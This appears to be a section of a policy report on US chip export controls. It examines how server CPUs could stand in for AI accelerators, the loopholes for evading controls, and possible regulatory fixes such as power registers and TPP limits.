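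These results come from the company that sells the processors, and its engineers tested only one request at a time. Commercial services handle many requests together, which lets the chip read a weight once and use it for several users. Arithmetic speed then matters more, which favors accelerators. Yang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared a mid-range Xeon with NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation GPU. The CPU was competitive on the expert layers of a smaller model when it processed few tokens at once, but the GPU's lead grew with the number of tokens.

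Some cloud companies still find CPUs good enough. CSET reports that Alibaba Cloud has advertised fifth-generation Xeons, the family that includes the 8592+, as an alternative to AI chips for running models. The South Korean company Naver was replacing NVIDIA GPUs with Xeons for some applications.

### CPUs beside a GPU

Adding one or two GPUs to a CPU server can work better than using either kind of chip alone. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts take up most of the memory, so they stay in the CPUs' memory. The GPU runs the parts of the model that every token uses, which are small enough to fit in its own memory.

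Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing built KTransformers to do this efficiently. With earlier software, DeepSeek-V3 generated 4.7 tokens per second on two Xeons and an A100 GPU. KTransformers raised this to 5.9. A further change let the CPUs finish some of the experts' computations while the GPU started on the next layer. This made generation about a third faster and lowered the model's average test scores by no more than half a percentage point.

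Compressing the weights to 4 bits helps more, because the CPUs have less data to read. Wang and colleagues report that KTransformers generates about 16 tokens per second with such a model. They then built a faster system with two low-end AMD server CPUs and one or two RTX 5090 gaming graphics cards. It generated 28 tokens per second with the compressed model and 21.5 with the original 8-bit weights. Both speeds exceed the 20 tokens per second that they treat as the minimum for a good cloud service.

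| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second (one user) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | Two Xeon 6980Ps | 14.7 | LMSYS |
| 70-billion-weight model, 8-bit | Two Xeon 6980Ps | 13.1 | LMSYS |
| DeepSeek-V3, uncompressed | Two Xeons and an A100 | 5.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | Two Xeons and a GPU | 16 | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | Two AMD CPUs and one or two RTX 5090s | 28 | Wang and colleagues |
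| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | Two AMD CPUs and one or two RTX 5090s | 21.5 | Wang and colleagues |

The rows show that one server can run a very large model at a useful speed for one person. They don't allow a fair comparison of processors, because the software, compression and GPUs differ between rows.

Serving several users at once is harder because their tokens usually need different experts, so the CPUs have to read more weights for each additional user. kvcache-ai, the group that maintains KTransformers, reports 87.6 tokens per second for eight simultaneous users of DeepSeek-R1, or about 11 each, using eight data-centre GPUs as well as a Xeon CPU.

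CPUs can also help adapt a finished model to a new purpose. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. kvcache-ai has software that does this for DeepSeek-V3 with 1.3 TB of ordinary memory and 70 GB of GPU memory, which a single H100 could provide. Adapting a model this way takes far less computing than training one from scratch, and a developer can start from weights that anyone can download.

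Writing an answer hardly depends on a CPU's matrix engine. The AMD processors that Wang and colleagues used don't have one, and KTransformers switches from AMX to the ordinary vector units when it writes answers to short prompts. AMX matters more for reading long prompts, but a GPU can do that instead. In Wang and colleagues' system, a single RTX 5090 could process a 32,000-token prompt in under 30 seconds, and they estimate that KTransformers would take about 100 seconds with AMX. Disabling a CPU's matrix engine would greatly reduce its TPP but might barely slow its writing for one user.

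## How the gap could be used and what would narrow it

A developer who can't get enough accelerators could use CPUs to run trained models, build a CPU cluster that doesn't appear in any chip record, buy accelerators sold as CPUs, or have foreign factories make CPUs designed in China. Running trained models is the most useful of these and the hardest to prevent. All four yield much less than smuggling accelerators or renting them abroad.

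### Running finished models on CPUs

CSET argues that exempting CPUs from the chip controls would help China by giving its companies more chips for running AI models and letting them move the accelerators that now do this work to developing new models.

Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s and uses 6,000 for training and 4,000 for answering users. If CPUs handled a quarter of the answering, the company could move 1,000 H100s to training, and a 90-day training run would take about 77 days, even though the CPUs did none of the training.

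How fast a chip generates answers depends mostly on its memory bandwidth, and an H100 has about four times as much as Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P. Replacing 1,000 H100s would therefore take about 4,000 of these Xeons, which cost about $50 million at list price, compared with $30 million for 1,000 more H100s. A company that couldn't buy H100s freely might accept the higher price.

The estimate favours the CPUs, because accelerators do better when a service handles many requests at once. CPUs are probably best suited to small models, models with few users, and jobs that can run overnight.

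The benefit also depends on which accelerators the company frees. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market and reduced its computing speed to comply with the export rules. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, fewer than the 190 trillion of the 64-core Xeon 8592+, but it has about 11 times the Xeon's memory bandwidth. This makes it good for generating answers but poor for training, so a company would gain little by using CPUs to free H20s for training.

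The H20 comparison also shows why TPP, the US measure of arithmetic speed, is badly suited to restricting this use. A limit on memory bandwidth would be more relevant. One set at 1 TB per second would cover Intel's next Xeon, at 1.6, but not the 6980P, at 0.84.

Such a limit would also cover processors that companies buy for databases and scientific work. Buyers could get around it by using more CPUs that are slower, because separate servers can answer separate users without exchanging much data. An effective rule would have to cover ordinary servers, which would cause most of the harm to trade described earlier. Accepting this use is probably better than trying to stop it.

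### Agents need ordinary processors

AI agents create a different kind of demand for CPUs, because an agent that writes a program may compile and test it many times before finishing a task.

Running AI agents could take far more CPUs per accelerator than the one CPU for every four or more AI chips that CSET described. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 agents are working at once, and each spends 60% of its time waiting for the model and 40% running code on four CPU cores. On average, 400 agents are running code at any moment, which takes 1,600 cores, or 25 CPUs with 64 cores each. The other 600 are waiting for the model, and if one accelerator can serve 50 agents at a time, they need 12 accelerators. That is about two CPUs per accelerator. The real ratio depends heavily on the task, since an agent that only reads and summarises documents needs far less CPU time.

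Demand from AI agents makes running models on CPUs more expensive, because the same processors are needed for work that accelerators do badly. It is also a legitimate reason to place very large CPU orders, so a purchase of 10,000 server CPUs is even weaker evidence of secret AI training than it used to be.

In theory, a government could slow a rival's use of agents by restricting CPUs, no matter what accelerators the rival had. But the work agents do on CPUs, such as compiling a program, doesn't require a matrix engine or a high TPP, so the restriction would have to cover ordinary server processors in bulk. It would affect banks and hospitals as much as AI companies.

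### A large cluster that no chip record shows

A developer might choose CPUs because no registry or location check covers them. In a country that limited large training runs, the lack of tracking could matter more to the developer than the processors' speed.

Some proposals for checking such limits would make this easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors first exclude data centres that can't support a large training run, probably by labelling certain chips as AI chips and ignoring the rest. Inspectors could then exclude a building with 20,000 server CPUs.

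The cost and difficulty of training on CPUs would still put most developers off. As calculated earlier, training a model on the scale of GPT-4 would take at least 22,600 of the 64-core Xeons for 90 days, and software that can keep 11,300 servers working together.

One way to find such a cluster is to register data centres by their power capacity, whichever chips they contain. This works better for CPU clusters than for accelerator clusters. A 10-megawatt threshold would cover the 11-megawatt Xeon cluster but miss the 4-megawatt H100 cluster that could do the same training.

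Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, partly because AI chips have a narrow supply chain and are closely connected to the activity that governments want to limit. Neither reason applies to CPUs, so a power register is more attractive for CPUs than for AI chips. Their other objections to a register still apply, since covert data centres may be hard to detect and several small ones could train a model together.

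Data centres already measure their electricity use, so the paperwork for registering them would be modest. The European Union requires those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report on their energy use. To stay below that threshold, an operator would have to split an 11-megawatt cluster among more than 20 sites. Deciding which sites to inspect would be harder, because most of the registered buildings would have nothing to do with large AI models.

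A power register would also miss small but dangerous projects. Training a biological model with 10²³ operations takes a hundredth of the computing in the GPT-4 example, which about 230 Xeons drawing a little over 100 kilowatts could supply. No sensible threshold would be low enough to cover every building that uses that much power.

The United States also can't make data centres in China register, so it would need either a treaty or its own intelligence. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence among the few methods a state might be able to use without the other side's cooperation. They also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which work equally well for any type of chip. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A cluster of 11,300 servers would probably need a large staff.

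Cloud companies could check the identity of developers who rent CPUs from them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November 2026 rule already requires data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from China and other listed countries. However, this requirement is part of a control on advanced chips, so it does not cover data centres that rent out only uncontrolled CPUs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

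A government could limit the checks to customers who rent, say, 5,000 server CPUs for a month. Checking everyone who rents a CPU would be excessive, since that includes anyone with a small website. Cloud companies already have contracts and billing records for customers that large, so the extra cost should be small. The rule would still depend on cooperation from providers in other countries, and a dishonest customer could split the order among several companies.

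### Accelerators sold as CPUs

Whether a chip is called a CPU makes little difference under the existing export controls, which cover any processor above the thresholds. It would matter much more under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, which excludes CPUs by name. Under that version, a company that persuaded officials to treat its AI chip as a CPU could sell it without any check on where it went afterwards.

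Tachyum's Prodigy, three versions of which may need a full licence for China, shows why the classification could be difficult. The company describes it as a processor for ordinary programs as well as AI. It uses its own instruction set, and CSET notes that each core includes a large matrix processor. Tachyum announced the design years before the rules existed, so the Prodigy is not an attempt to evade them, but someone who wanted to evade them could copy the approach.

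A second approach is to put CPU and GPU cores in the same package. AMD's MI300A has 24 CPU cores, 228 GPU units and high-bandwidth memory, and it can run an operating system without a separate CPU. It performs about 981 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,700, almost the same as the H100's. The bill's exclusion doesn't extend to GPUs "or similar products", so it probably wouldn't exempt the MI300A, though a lawyer could argue that it does.

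Few companies are likely to design a chip just to exploit the gap. The work takes years and costs a lot, and Congress or Commerce could close the gap before the chip was ready. An existing accelerator maker could exploit it more easily by adding a few CPU cores to its next product.

The simplest way to narrow the gap is a threshold that applies whatever the product is called. But if it were set at the main export threshold, a TPP of 4,800, the bill would cover the Xeon 6980P (TPP about 6,700), an ordinary server processor that Congress apparently meant to leave out.

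Officials also couldn't identify disguised accelerators by how much of their performance comes from matrix engines, because Intel's AMX matrix engine already provides about seven-eighths of the TPP of the 8592+, a general-purpose CPU.

It would be better to exclude only CPUs below a certain TPP. For example, a limit of 12,000 would separate the H100 and the MI300A from every Xeon on sale, and probably from the next generation too, which should reach about 10,500. Today this would add almost no burden for CPU makers. But the difference in TPP between the two groups is shrinking, so Congress would have to let Commerce change the limit.

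### Chinese CPUs from foreign factories

A Chinese company can design its own CPU and pay a foreign foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, to make it. The company gets more advanced manufacturing than Chinese factories offer, and the finished processor contains no location check or licence unless its designer adds one. The designer could also include a large matrix engine and misstate the chip's speed.

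US rules apply to foreign foundries because those foundries use American technology. Since October 2023, a foundry has had to investigate any design that combines more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, the warning sign mentioned earlier.

This memory sits beside the processor in the same package, so the people making the chip can see it. Most CPUs instead use separate memory modules on the circuit board, which the computer's builder or owner installs later. So a server CPU with 90 billion transistors would usually lack one of the two features and raise no warning. CSET mentions an exception, a series of Intel Xeons with high-bandwidth memory.

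The warning sign was also weak for accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the export thresholds. A designer could also order pieces of silicon with 45 billion transistors each and have another company package two together. The foundry might not know about the packaging, and its contract could forbid it from examining the customer's design files.

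BIS called the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "not hypothetical". In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one found in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Sophgo also designs server CPUs, so a foundry could not have judged what an order was for just from its customer's line of business.

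Under the 2025 rule, by contrast, BIS presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes with a roughly 16-nanometre or newer process is an advanced data-centre chip that needs a licence. The presumption covers CPUs too, because it doesn't depend on the kind of logic chip or on its memory.

The rule gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer meets certain conditions that make it "authorized";
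- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- a packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

The foundry or packager estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the chip's area by the number that the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a chip of 300 square millimetres has:

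300 × 100 million = 30 billion transistors

Lying about a chip's area is much harder than lying about its speed, because the foundry can measure the area itself. The estimate covers everything in the finished package, so a designer can't avoid the limit by joining two smaller pieces.

For comparison, Apple's M4 has 28 billion transistors, and AMD's 96-core server processor from 2022 has about 90 billion. The limit therefore separates most laptop chips from large server CPUs. It is much less accurate at identifying AI chips, because the AMD processor has no matrix engine and is slow at AI work compared with an accelerator of similar size.

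For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, which will make it slightly easier for CPUs to meet. BIS presumably considers such chips less useful for AI, but the higher limit also gives CPU designers room for a larger matrix engine.

In November 2026 BIS made the rule stricter. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, explains that staying below the transistor limit no longer helps if the chip's designer or its ultimate parent company is in China, Russia or certain other countries. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The US government wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips divided into pieces that each fell below the limit.

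These designers now have to be approved or authorized, and the 2025 rule made companies with a Chinese parent ineligible for approval. Together, the two rules seem to prevent a Chinese CPU designer from using a modern foreign foundry without a US licence, even for a small chip. This closes most of the gap that CSET identified, although BIS's stated aim was to control advanced chips in general.

Some of the burden falls on companies with no ties to China. A small designer in Malaysia can no longer rely on a packager's assurance that its chip is harmless. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, including Samsung, and 이 reports concern that they will lose business.

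Becoming an approved designer doesn't seem to involve much paperwork. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the application deadline from April to 31 December 2026 and expected the change to add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of work, or about 19 hours each. These figures exclude the time applicants spend waiting for a decision.

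Foundries may not follow the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* covers a House member's call for the government to make chipmakers investigate their customers properly. A front company can still hide its real owner, and the rule doesn't affect CPUs that Chinese factories make for Chinese designers.

### CPUs with the matrix engine disabled

An American chipmaker can sell a CPU abroad with its matrix engine disabled. Intel did something similar with AVX-512, a vector extension in some cores of its 2021 desktop and laptop processors, known as Alder Lake. According to CSET, Intel first disabled the extension with microcode and later fused it off, which permanently changes the chip before it leaves the factory.

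Some Alder Lake owners kept using AVX-512 by staying with older motherboard software, which they couldn't do on chips with AVX-512 fused off. A government that wanted its export controls to rely on disabled matrix engines would therefore need to require fuses or some other permanent change.

Disabling AMX would make a secret training cluster much less practical. If the 8592+ had to use its vector units instead, and they ran at the same share of their peak speed as AMX, training the GPT-4-scale model would take about 180,000 CPUs rather than 22,600. The CPUs alone, without servers, would cost around $2.1 billion.

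Disabling the engine would do little to stop a company from running trained models, since CPUs hardly need it to generate answers. The company could still run its models on the disabled CPUs and free its accelerators for training.

NVIDIA's earlier products for China show that a chip can remain useful for training AI models if a company removes the wrong feature. After the October 2022 controls, NVIDIA made versions of its accelerators with slower links between chips, such as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. BIS found that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and it tightened the rules a year after the original controls.

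Selling CPUs with the feature disabled is a cheap way for the chipmaker to keep its Chinese customers. It can make them from the same silicon, though it has to test, store and sell them separately. Some customers would lose a feature they use for ordinary purposes, such as recommending products. The government would mainly have to tell companies how to calculate a CPU's speed, so they could check whether a version complies.

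### A review triggered by CPU performance

The government could hold off on restricting CPUs and decide in advance when to reconsider. The Commerce Department would publish a few measurements of the fastest server CPUs each year and carry out a full review if any measurement passed a set level.

Intel's fastest CPU with AMX had a TPP of about 2,850 in early 2023 and 6,700 in 2024, and the model due in 2027 should reach about 10,500. That is a doubling roughly every two years. If that trend continued, an Intel CPU would pass the H100's TPP of 15,800 in about 2028.

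Accelerators will also have improved by then, so a government trying to keep a rival from building the best models should watch the ratio between accelerators and CPUs. The ratio was 5.4 in 2024, and the government might start a review if it fell below three. A government worried about one particular dangerous capability would care more about the absolute level.

The review should consider memory bandwidth as well as peak arithmetic, because bandwidth is important for running finished models. It should also consider any evidence that someone has trained a large model on CPUs, since officials would learn more from a real training run than from any datasheet.

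A yearly check would probably take a few specialists a few weeks. Most of the information is public. The Chip Security Act already includes regular studies of possible improvements to chip security, and Congress could add CPUs to them.

Officials also reviewed the old computer-speed limits often, but mostly to keep up with the market. A review of CPUs would be more useful if the law told officials to consider what the processors could do for AI, as well as how many companies sold them. The law should also require officials to publish their reasons, so that Congress could see whether they had assessed the processors' usefulness for AI.

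### How CPUs compare with smuggled and rented accelerators

A company that wants to evade the controls can also try to obtain the accelerators themselves. More than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to the uncertain estimate cited earlier. If they were all H100s, matching them for training would take about 3.2 million of the 64-core Xeons, close to a fifth of all server CPUs with matrix engines sold worldwide in a year. The Xeons would cost about $37 billion at list price.

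Individual smuggling cases can also be large. AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026) puts one at $2.5 billion, enough to buy about 80,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Investigators have examined Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of sending NVIDIA chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that no charges or court filings were public on 1 December.

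Some Chinese companies may have obtained accelerators without smuggling, by having their subsidiaries abroad buy them from American firms. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that the government left this loophole open for about a year after it stopped enforcing an earlier rule in May 2025. Nobody has published figures for such sales, but orders from Southeast Asia rose sharply. In May 2026 the Commerce Department made clear that these sales needed a licence, but it let companies keep using the chips they already had.

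Renting was even easier. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that until November 2026 the controls therefore didn't stop foreign data centres from renting advanced chips to Chinese customers. There is no public total for the computing those customers rented.

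The new rule has reduced this advantage but not removed it. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those below the limit need no licence under this rule and can provide the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Matching that for training would take about 5,300 Xeons, costing more than $60 million.

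The table ranks the options by how much useful AI computing they would probably provide. The order of the first two is uncertain because the amount of rented computing is unknown.

| Option | Likely yield | Main obstacle in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling accelerators | Hundreds of thousands of chips, if the estimate is right | Prosecution, and possibly location checks |
| Renting accelerators abroad | Unknown, probably large | The November limit on remote access |
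| Running finished models on CPUs | About 1,000 H100s freed for every 4,000 of the fastest Xeons | Price, shortages and slower service |
| Having foreign foundries make Chinese CPUs | More CPUs, mostly useful for running models and agents | Foundries need a licence to supply them |
| Selling accelerators as CPUs | Potentially large for each chip, but few suitable products | Export controls still apply |
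| Building a secret CPU cluster | Perhaps one large model every few months | Networks, software and cost |

The smuggling and rental cases above involve accelerators. Alibaba Cloud's promotion of Xeons for AI is not evasion, because the company could buy them legally. The clusters that Chinese organisations built under the older controls on fast computers are a closer precedent, although ordinary processors were a much better substitute for those computers than CPUs are for accelerators now.

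A Chinese buyer who can't get an NVIDIA chip can also buy a Chinese accelerator. FDD describes the Chinese military as running a growing share of Huawei processors while still trying to buy NVIDIA's. CPUs therefore compete with Chinese accelerators as well as with smuggled chips.

The ranking could change if better enforcement made smuggled H100s more expensive. Four of the fastest Xeons cost about $50,000 and can generate answers about as fast as one H100, so a buyer who only needed to generate answers might prefer the Xeons if a smuggled H100 cost more than $50,000. For training, the threshold is about $81,000, the price of seven 64-core Xeons. Both figures exclude servers and electricity, and the 2026 rise in Chinese CPU prices would add at least 40% to them.
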